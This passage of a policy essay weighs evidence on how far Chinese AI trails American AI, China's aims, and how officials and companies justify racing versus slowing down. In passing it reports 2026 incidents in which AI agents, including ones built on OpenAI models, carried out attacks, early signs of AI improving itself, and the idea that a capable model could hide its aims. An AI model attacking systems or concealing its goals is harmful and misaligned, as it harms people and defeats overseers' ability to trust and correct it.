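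The choice of tests also affects these estimates. Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single set of tests cannot fairly compare models over several years, because each test suits the models of its own period. Easy tests hide differences between the best models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Prices ranged from $4.08 for an Alibaba model to $48.99 for one of Anthropic's, but most of the models got every function right, so the results provide very little evidence about which country leads.

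Most of the recent figures concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their models closed and some American companies publish theirs, so open-weight AI is not the same as Chinese AI. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found the same gap for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

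In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking and other cyber tasks. A later estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range. It is based on comparing GLM-5.3 with closed models on cyber tasks alone.

| What the comparison covers | Period | Lag |
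|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | On release, late 2026 | About 2 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Two Chinese open-weight models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
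| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | Late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All of these comparisons use public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, the writer's own guess, to the American lead, which would make it about nine months.

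China is still behind the United States in AI, but by months rather than years. David Sacks, who led AI policy in the Trump White House, was close to the evidence when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead. But his conclusion that "every month counts" also depends on assumptions about what China would do with a lead and how long that lead would last.

### How fast China would move alone

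A seven-month lag suggests that the United States could slow down by seven months before China passed it. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down by more, because Chinese developers, like the rival in Gan's model, depend partly on the leader's progress. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after American companies first use it.

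The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to measure part of this effect. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that copying from the outputs of American models cuts that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

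If that is right, officials who expect China to keep advancing at its present speed during an American slowdown are overestimating its future progress, even if they measure today's lag perfectly. But the evidence is thin, because the think tank had few experiments from which to estimate the effect of copying, and nobody has seen what Chinese companies would do without a leader to follow.

Recent American measures may soon show how heavily Chinese AI progress depends on American models and chips. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data taken by copiers by 90–99%. The US government has also tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed releases as a result. If China depends on American technology as heavily as ChinaTalk thinks, the lag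 should grow well beyond seven months in 2027. If the lag stays the same, hawks who expected China to keep pace on its own will have a better case, unless Chinese companies have found ways around the restrictions.

A longer lag might not change anyone's policy. On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could comfortably slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She attributes this to an anxiety about China that makes people notice evidence of Chinese success and discount evidence of Chinese weakness. A few conversations cannot establish that, and some officials may want a wide margin because a rival could have a stronger model in secret.

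### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the USCC made the most hawkish official proposal about AI of that year. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The programme would give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies and get the military's highest priority for supplies. All 12 commissioners approved the annual report containing the recommendation, USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024).

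One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence the same day. He reports in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the 793-page document mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

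The chapter on technology contains much evidence that China wants to be strong in AI. It describes large state investments, military uses of AI, a national plan to lead the field by 2030 and a hope of "leapfrogging" the United States. All of this would be likely whether or not Chinese leaders were trying to build AGI, so it is weak evidence that they are.

Lovely also criticises the Commission's grasp of the subject. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans at all mental tasks that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A country could be close to matching humans but still far from surpassing the best of them, so without a settled definition, nobody can say what would prove Helberg wrong.

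Lovely does not claim that China was not racing. Commissioners also received classified briefings, and the Commission can put what it learns from them in a classified annex, so Helberg may have known something he could not publish. That is a reason to withhold judgment on his private belief, but it does not give the public a reason to share that belief.

A commissioner could also defend the recommendation without Helberg's claim. The chapter argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, particularly where being first brings an advantage. On that view, the United States should build AGI first even if China has barely started. Such an argument from the stakes can justify acting on an unlikely threat, but the recommendation does not address how likely a Chinese programme was or how much danger an American race would add.

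The same chapter found that the United States led in AI models, chips and computing power, and quoted the estimates that China was at least one or two years behind. R1 appeared two months later. If anything, the Commission underestimated China's strength, though one of its members made an unsupported claim about China's aims.

### What Chinese plans say about AGI

Hawks most often quote the 2017 plan by China's State Council, the country's cabinet, to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lovely points out that the plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry. He puts that at about $190 billion in today's money, not far above a recent market forecast of $155 billion for China in 2030. The target looks like one for ordinary industrial growth, since AGI would presumably be worth far more. But officials wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what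 they wanted in 2024.

Newer statements are open to more than one reading. In March 2024, Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the economy. *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26*, from the American Foreign Policy Council, treats this as a renewed commitment to world leadership and says China means to achieve it through close cooperation between civilian companies and the military. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites the same initiative as part of a strategy of wide adoption. It says Chinese planners expect models tailored to factories and shops to bring benefits sooner than frontier models, whereas the United States is betting on AGI. Schmidt has also moved towards this view. He and Selina Xu argue that AGI has distracted American companies while China concentrates on practical uses.

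The two readings are compatible. A country could seek world leadership in AI, and gain a great deal of power, by putting AI into every factory without trying to build AGI. So the AFPC could be right about China's ambition and still not support Helberg's claim.

Lovely does not discuss some evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. Researchers at Georgetown University argued in 2022 that Chinese scientists were pursuing several routes to general AI with state support.

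Some company leaders have stated their aims much more plainly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in early 2025 that it was Alibaba's goal too.

Helberg had a point about certain Chinese companies, but the public evidence in 2024 pointed against a Chinese state programme comparable to the one he was recommending. The Commission's own chapter counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models and quoted the head of Baidu, one of the largest, complaining that so many models wasted scarce computing power. A government rushing to build AGI would probably have pooled that computing power.

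A hawk can fairly answer that the United States had no state programme either, yet American companies were still racing. But this reply weakens the case for a Manhattan Project, because a race among companies does not show that China's government has committed to winning one.

Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, came back from meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 with a similar impression. According to the writer Gwern's summary of Hsu's account, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, officials and investors showed no interest in an AI arms race and were confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. The account is second-hand and rests on one man's conversations, but it carries some weight because Hsu had no record of playing down Chinese science. His contacts may have underestimated their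 own companies, since DeepSeek needed only months to catch up.

China's behaviour since then has not settled whether it seeks a decisive lead in AI. Its best developers still publish many of their strongest models, which would be odd if the state wanted to build such a lead in secret. But a company that is behind gives away little by publishing, and gains users. It would be more telling if Beijing forbade publication once a Chinese model took the lead.

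It is also unclear whether China's strategy of wide adoption has worked. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. It also cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26% in the United States. As with frontier models, an American official could find figures to support the view that either country is ahead.

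### How Chinese officials see American aims

Chinese leaders say the United States wants to hold China back. In March 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up China's drive for self-reliance in science and technology. Chinese officials also speak of "chokepoint" technologies, which foreigners control and could cut off. A state newspaper listed 35 of them in 2018, including chipmaking machines. The USCC traces this attitude partly to an old fear of domination by technologically superior foreign powers.

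"Containment" is a partly accurate description of American policy on advanced technology. Besides the programme to race to AGI, the USCC recommended a task force to work out how to limit China's access to, and development of, advanced technologies that threaten American security. American officials would say that they object to dangerous technologies, not to China's growth, but a Chinese analyst who read both recommendations could reasonably doubt that.

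Official complaints about containment are a poor basis for judging what Chinese analysts believe in private, because they also help to justify spending and to blame foreigners for economic trouble. According to Gwern, Hsu's contacts seemed more amused than alarmed by American talk of AGI. If many officials shared that attitude, they were overestimating American hostility in general while giving little thought to AGI, the project that many Americans considered most important.

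Each side's progress seems to have frightened the other. In May 2017 a program built by Google's AI lab DeepMind beat China's best player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", and the State Council issued its AI plan two months later. American hawks have quoted that plan ever since as proof of China's ambitions. In 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model caused similar alarm in the United States, though neither R1 nor the Go match was an act of government policy.

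No known study has scored Chinese forecasts of American AI policy the way Friedman scored the judgments of NATO officials, so it is unknown whether Chinese analysts misjudge the United States more or less often than Americans misjudge China.

### Whether the errors favour hawks

Claims about China's strength have erred in both directions rather than consistently in the hawkish one. Some Americans overestimated China in 2021, others underestimated it in 2024, and many overestimated it again for a time after R1. Schmidt's statements went from alarm to confidence in three years. Estimates of Soviet forces swung in a similar way after the supposed missile gap.

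The record is also too small to rule out a bias. As with the Cold War estimates, the best-known claims are not a fair sample, and the people who made them read the same news and influence one another. Many of the claims are too vague to check, because "caught up" could refer to test scores, usefulness at work or the ability to invent new methods.

The record on China's aims is weaker still. Helberg's claim was more hawkish than the published evidence supported, but one such claim doesn't establish a pattern, and later events have not proved it false. An official who was certain in 2024 that China would never seek AGI would also have gone beyond the evidence.

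Better data on beliefs about China's strength would be easy to collect. Every January, a few hundred officials and analysts could privately forecast how many months behind the best Chinese model would be in December. If their median forecast were three months and the measured lag were seven, year after year, they would have a bias toward overestimating China's strength. The organisers should name the index in advance and measure the lag from the same starting point each year. Otherwise, a forecaster could claim success by picking whichever figure was closer to the forecast, such as Raschka's 64 days or Epoch AI's seven months.

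Forecasts about aims would have to be about actions that outsiders can observe. Officials could state the probability that Beijing will, within two years, order several companies to pool their chips for one training run, ban the release of leading open-weight models, or move prominent researchers into a secret programme. Chinese analysts could answer matching questions about Washington, such as whether Congress will fund the AGI programme that the USCC proposed. Some of these events could have innocent causes, so the forecasters should say beforehand how much each one would change their estimate of the rival's aims. A forecaster who raises that estimate whether Beijing bans open-weight releases or allows them is not learning from the evidence.

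## How governments and companies have justified racing

Officials and executives rarely publish forecasts about a rival that anyone can score. Their speeches and policy documents still give some idea of whether they have weighed the dangers. Three tests are useful:

1. Does the speaker give a probability, or say at what point the policy would change?
2. Does the position change when the evidence or the stakes change?
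3. Does the speaker apply the same precaution to misalignment, which may also be irreversible, as to a Chinese lead?

Failing a test does not prove that a speaker holds a biased belief. Speeches are poorly suited to discussing probabilities, which officials may weigh in classified papers instead. A speaker may also want a policy for reasons other than bias or caution, such as profit or votes, and use whatever argument will win support for it. Such a speaker might privately think China is no threat.

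| Test | Cautious speaker | Speaker with a biased belief | Interested speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability or threshold | Can give one that fits the evidence | May give one, but it is too high | Has reason to avoid figures that others could check |
| Response to change | Moves in either direction as evidence arrives | Explains away reassuring evidence | Moves when the interest or the audience changes |
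| Misalignment | Holds both dangers to the same standard | May take misalignment seriously and still overrate China | Stresses whichever danger favours the policy |

### Hegseth on speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth made his remark about alignment in the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told commanders and senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not give a probability for either risk or say when the risks of imperfect alignment would outweigh those of moving too slowly.

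In its favour, the memorandum is about how quickly the armed forces should adopt commercial models, not how quickly companies should build superintelligence. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. In an office, "imperfect alignment" may mean only that a chatbot sometimes ignores an instruction, which its user can correct. A military that takes years to approve software could enter a war with obsolete tools. Hegseth also refers to classified annexes, which may compare the risks more fully.

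But the strategy also covers AI agents for battle management, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Nobody can undo a mistaken strike. Hegseth lists testing among the "blockers" to remove, and in a speech quoted by Air University he called such barriers "operational risks". He asked for regular figures on deployment speed, and for measures of how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but not for a count of accidents or near misses. Without that count, his department will find it hard to notice if the balance of risks changes.

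Hegseth also told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". Suppose that holding back a new model for 60 days of testing has a 5% chance of revealing a flaw that would have caused a loss of 20. Testing then prevents an expected loss of 1. If there is a 1% chance of war in those 60 days, and fighting it with the older model would add a loss of 50, the expected loss from the delay is 0.5, so the tests are worthwhile. An official who follows Hegseth's instruction treats the war as certain, which is the pseudo-certainty effect, and so puts the loss from delay at 50 and skips the tests. Hegseth could correctly reply that an army cannot change its peacetime habits overnight when a war starts, but that is a reason to make testing faster.

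Trump's own memorandum on AI and national security is more demanding than Hegseth's sentence, which doesn't fully describe the administration's view of alignment. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the memorandum makes assurance a term of the contract and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

### Vance and the AI Action Plan

Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three months later, he was less certain when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He ended his answer with a question about Americans ending up "enslaved".

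Vance's full answer is better than the quotation suggests. He identified the right uncertainty, whether the rival would also hold back, and implied that a pause might be possible if it would. This partly satisfies the second test. However, he gave no probability, and although Douthat had asked about losing control of AI, the only disaster Vance described was a Chinese victory.

If the case for racing depends on whether China would stop, finding out would be very valuable. *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan the White House published in July 2025, proposed enforcing export controls with technology that reports the location of advanced chips, but it did not propose ways to verify an agreement with China.

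The plan also describes milder stakes than Vance does. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country can win back market share and influence over technical standards, so this argument can't justify acting on a small probability in the way that an argument about permanent exploitation could.

The plan partly addresses misalignment. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, recommends research into how models work internally and how to control them, and tells the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. But it treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence. It also names no test result that would lead the government to slow a developer down, though it could have done so and been just as hawkish about China.

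### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

The most detailed argument for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought it strikingly plausible that companies would build AGI by 2027. He argued that AI systems would then automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of the work and wanted far better protection against Chinese spies.

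His argument does not depend on Helberg's claim that China was already racing. He expected an extraordinary Chinese effort once the country's leaders understood what AGI would mean, so the public evidence of Chinese aims in 2024 does less damage to his case. But an American crash programme would probably make them understand, and so provoke the effort he feared. He proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, though by then a Chinese leader might prefer sabotage.

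Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, does much better on the third test than Hegseth. He warned that things could easily go wrong during rapid self-improvement and wanted a lead partly to have time for safety work. Still, he regarded control as a solvable technical problem and thought the United States could prevent a Chinese victory only by winning. He gave checkable dates for AI progress but no level of misalignment risk at which the United States should stop, so his version of the lead-time reply leaves unclear when the lead is long enough to use.

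He also disclosed that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The disclosure is to his credit, and founding such a firm would be natural for anyone who believed what he wrote. But the firm also gave him a financial reason to favor the policy his beliefs led him to support.

### When the China argument suits the speaker

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could discourage careful debate even if no race was under way, and could encourage developers to neglect safety if one began. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that claims of a race between the United States and China to superintelligence went beyond the evidence and might bring about such a race.

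Companies have cited competition with China for many purposes. A photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing shows a prepared reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Copyright may well affect the race, but authors and newspapers were also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time.

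Companies have used the argument for racing to support opposite policies on chip exports. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called American export controls a failure, saying they had encouraged Chinese companies to build their own chips. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Both companies said they wanted American AI to stay ahead, and each recommended the policy that suited its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. At least one of them must be wrong about which policy serves that goal.

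A great deal of money is behind such arguments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A politician who fears a crash has a reason to oppose a slowdown regardless of what China is doing.

Changes of position are hard to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the Senate in 2023 that the government license powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. DeepSeek's success between the two hearings was new evidence about China, which could justify the change. But a new administration hostile to regulation had also taken office, which could also explain it.

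People who benefit from the argument for racing can still be right, but outsiders learn more when a speaker takes a position against their own interests.

### Amodei from 2024 to 2026

Amodei has written about both dangers for years, and he has changed his mind about the pace of development. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead by scaling up AI quickly and limiting their adversaries' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

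In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei described how democracies might use a lead in AI. He suggested that one or two years could be enough to develop methods for looking inside a model before AI became truly powerful. Few advocates of racing have been as specific. In September 2025, he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. That estimate covered the total risk and did not separate out the part due to racing.

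At the start of 2026 Amodei still thought it untenable to stop AI or slow it down substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he added that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood" about the dangers he described. He also wrote that the search for evidence of danger must be able to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger", which is close to the second test. Lawfare quotes this passage with approval. He was more definite about China. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his view that the country was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" in the meantime.

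In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. A June report from the company was more open to a pause under certain conditions. According to a summary by researchers at Fudan University, the report argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries. In September, Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, starting with steps that did not require China's agreement.

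His view of China hardly changed over these two years, and he still wanted chip controls and an American lead. But he changed his view of how fast his own side should go, citing evidence that included the July attack by AI agents and the first signs of AI improving itself. He also did not wait for the lead he had hoped for. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he now says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is at most the low end of the one or two years he had wanted.

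Anthropic has accepted some limits on its own development. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, a delay equal to between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, have had much the same access to new models as employees.

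A sceptic can still see self-interest in calls for regulation and delay. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would let incumbents shut out new competitors. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released two new frontier models and listed its shares on the stock market in November. The company's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei's latest essay came out, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt it much.

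Anthropic's decision in January will provide some evidence about why it delayed training. The company has said that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic resumes training because it has met goals that METR's researchers can check, the delay was probably what Amodei said it was, but if it resumes because Google is pulling ahead, it was willing to be cautious only while that did little to hurt its competitive position.

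Amodei's latest essay raises an objection to the first test by rejecting the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He is right that a single number doesn't show how much depends on the choices of developers and governments, but that is a reason to give two numbers, one for racing and one for slowing down.

### Testing the advocates of slowing down

Advocates of restraint often do no better on these tests. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gave a duration but no probability, and it did not mention China. In hindsight the omission did little harm to the argument, because Chinese models took about 15 months to match GPT-4. But the signatories could not have known that, and a reader worried that a rival would exploit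 the pause would have wanted the letter to address the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do address the rival in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are close to certain that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whether the United States, China or any other country built it. They therefore want an international ban that governments would back with force if necessary. Their position resembles the row in the earlier table where restraint is better however hostile the rival is.

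The second test is the weak point. A model that misbehaves supports their view, while they can explain a well-behaved model as too weak to be dangerous or clever enough to hide its aims. Either explanation may be correct, but if misbehaviour raises their estimate of the danger, good behaviour has to lower it, at least slightly.

Politicians who oppose racing can argue as briefly as those who support it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the passage VOA quotes, she does not say what should happen if China does not pause.

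Some proposals for a slowdown do better because they at least consider the possibility of cheating and rely on limits the other side could check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. This limit would be crude, since it would also restrict harmless uses of AI, but inspectors can count power stations and cooling plants far more easily than they can identify a secret training run.

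So did the employees of the leading AI companies who signed a joint statement in July 2026. More than 1,100 people, including Amodei, had signed by 30 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing AI. Fortune (2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. In effect, they wanted the ability to slow down later. By the earlier argument about irreversible choices, people who expect to learn more should want that ability. The signatories did not say what discovery should lead governments to use it.

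When people in the AI industry asked the government to slow it down, critics called them naive about China and accused them of seeking rules that would protect their employers. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in those complaints, and in the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down first.

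### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed anyone's position

The agent incidents of 2026 were new evidence about misalignment, so they suit the second test. They did not necessarily give a cautious official enough reason to change policy. Suppose the official thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the misalignment risk is 2% if neither side races, 30% if one side does and 60% if both do, and a four-in-five chance that these risks are 2%, 10% and 20%. With the losses used earlier, the threshold for racing is about 27%.

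Suppose that incidents of this kind are three times as likely if the higher risk estimates are correct. The incidents then raise the chance that those estimates are correct from 20% to 43%, and racing is the better choice only if the chance of Chinese cheating is above 34%. An official who puts that chance at 30% should switch from racing to restraint, while one who puts it at 50% should go on racing. An official can therefore learn from the incidents and keep the same policy, but keeping the same estimate of the risk is much harder to defend.

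Altman and Amodei, whose companies' agents caused the incidents, both say they slowed internal development, and Altman says this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Since the companies knew more about the incidents than anyone else, their reaction is some evidence that the danger was worth taking seriously, though they also had reputations to repair.

Trump's response is harder to interpret. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the Shenzhen summit in November he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But afterwards he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations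 for safety purposes".

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes that remark and two others that suggest how Trump sees the stakes. He would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he believes that "whoever wins SI wins". SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. The objection to rules is about money and would apply even if China had no AI industry. The remark about winning assumes a lasting lead, which is the most disputed premise in the case for racing.

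On the strongest reading, Trump opposes rules imposed from outside but would accept limited ones that also bind China. That would be a reasonable response to new evidence from someone who still thinks the race matters. Politics may explain the softer tone equally well. His party had just lost both houses of Congress in elections where voters showed they were unhappy about AI, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

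Bessent's remarks after the summit do worse on the third test. He said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Yet agents built on OpenAI's models had carried out the best-known AI attack of the year. Bessent may have meant only attacks ordered by criminals or governments, for which Chinese open-weight models could well be the usual tools. Even then, a stronger American model would help defend against those attacks but could also carry out attacks that no criminal or government ordered.

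He also said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, as The Straits Times reported, and that the United States must stay ahead. Both can be true, but someone who thinks the lead in chips is that large should either accept some restraint in how fast American companies train models or explain why the lead leaves no room for it.

### What became of the talks with China

The "super intelligence" dialogue with China began modestly, with a first round in September that was part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to continue it and to set up the channel for reporting incidents. On the American side, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says the next meeting would take place by November. Xinhua's *Urgent*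 (2026) also gives November as the date.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had settled on 27 November. Whether they met is unclear. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as uncertain in December. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit.

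Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions is a weak signal of good intentions. Bessent announced it on television, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Chinese experts have been unenthusiastic about an American-led slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. To Beijing, an American executive who wants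 everyone to slow down while China stays behind also appears to have a vested interest.

These remarks do not prove that China would race through any pause, though an American hawk could read them that way. Gao and Gong were rejecting a slowdown that American companies had proposed on terms that would keep China in second place. A country that feared being held back would reject such terms as readily as one that wanted to dominate. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals also overlaps with Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Gong wanted to require companies to report incidents, and suggested that the two governments start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident.

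The dialogue could eventually help to answer Vance's question about whether China would pause too. The Institute for Progress recommends using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If either government refuses even to discuss verification there, the refusal would be informative but ambiguous, because it could come from a wish to cheat or a fear of spies.
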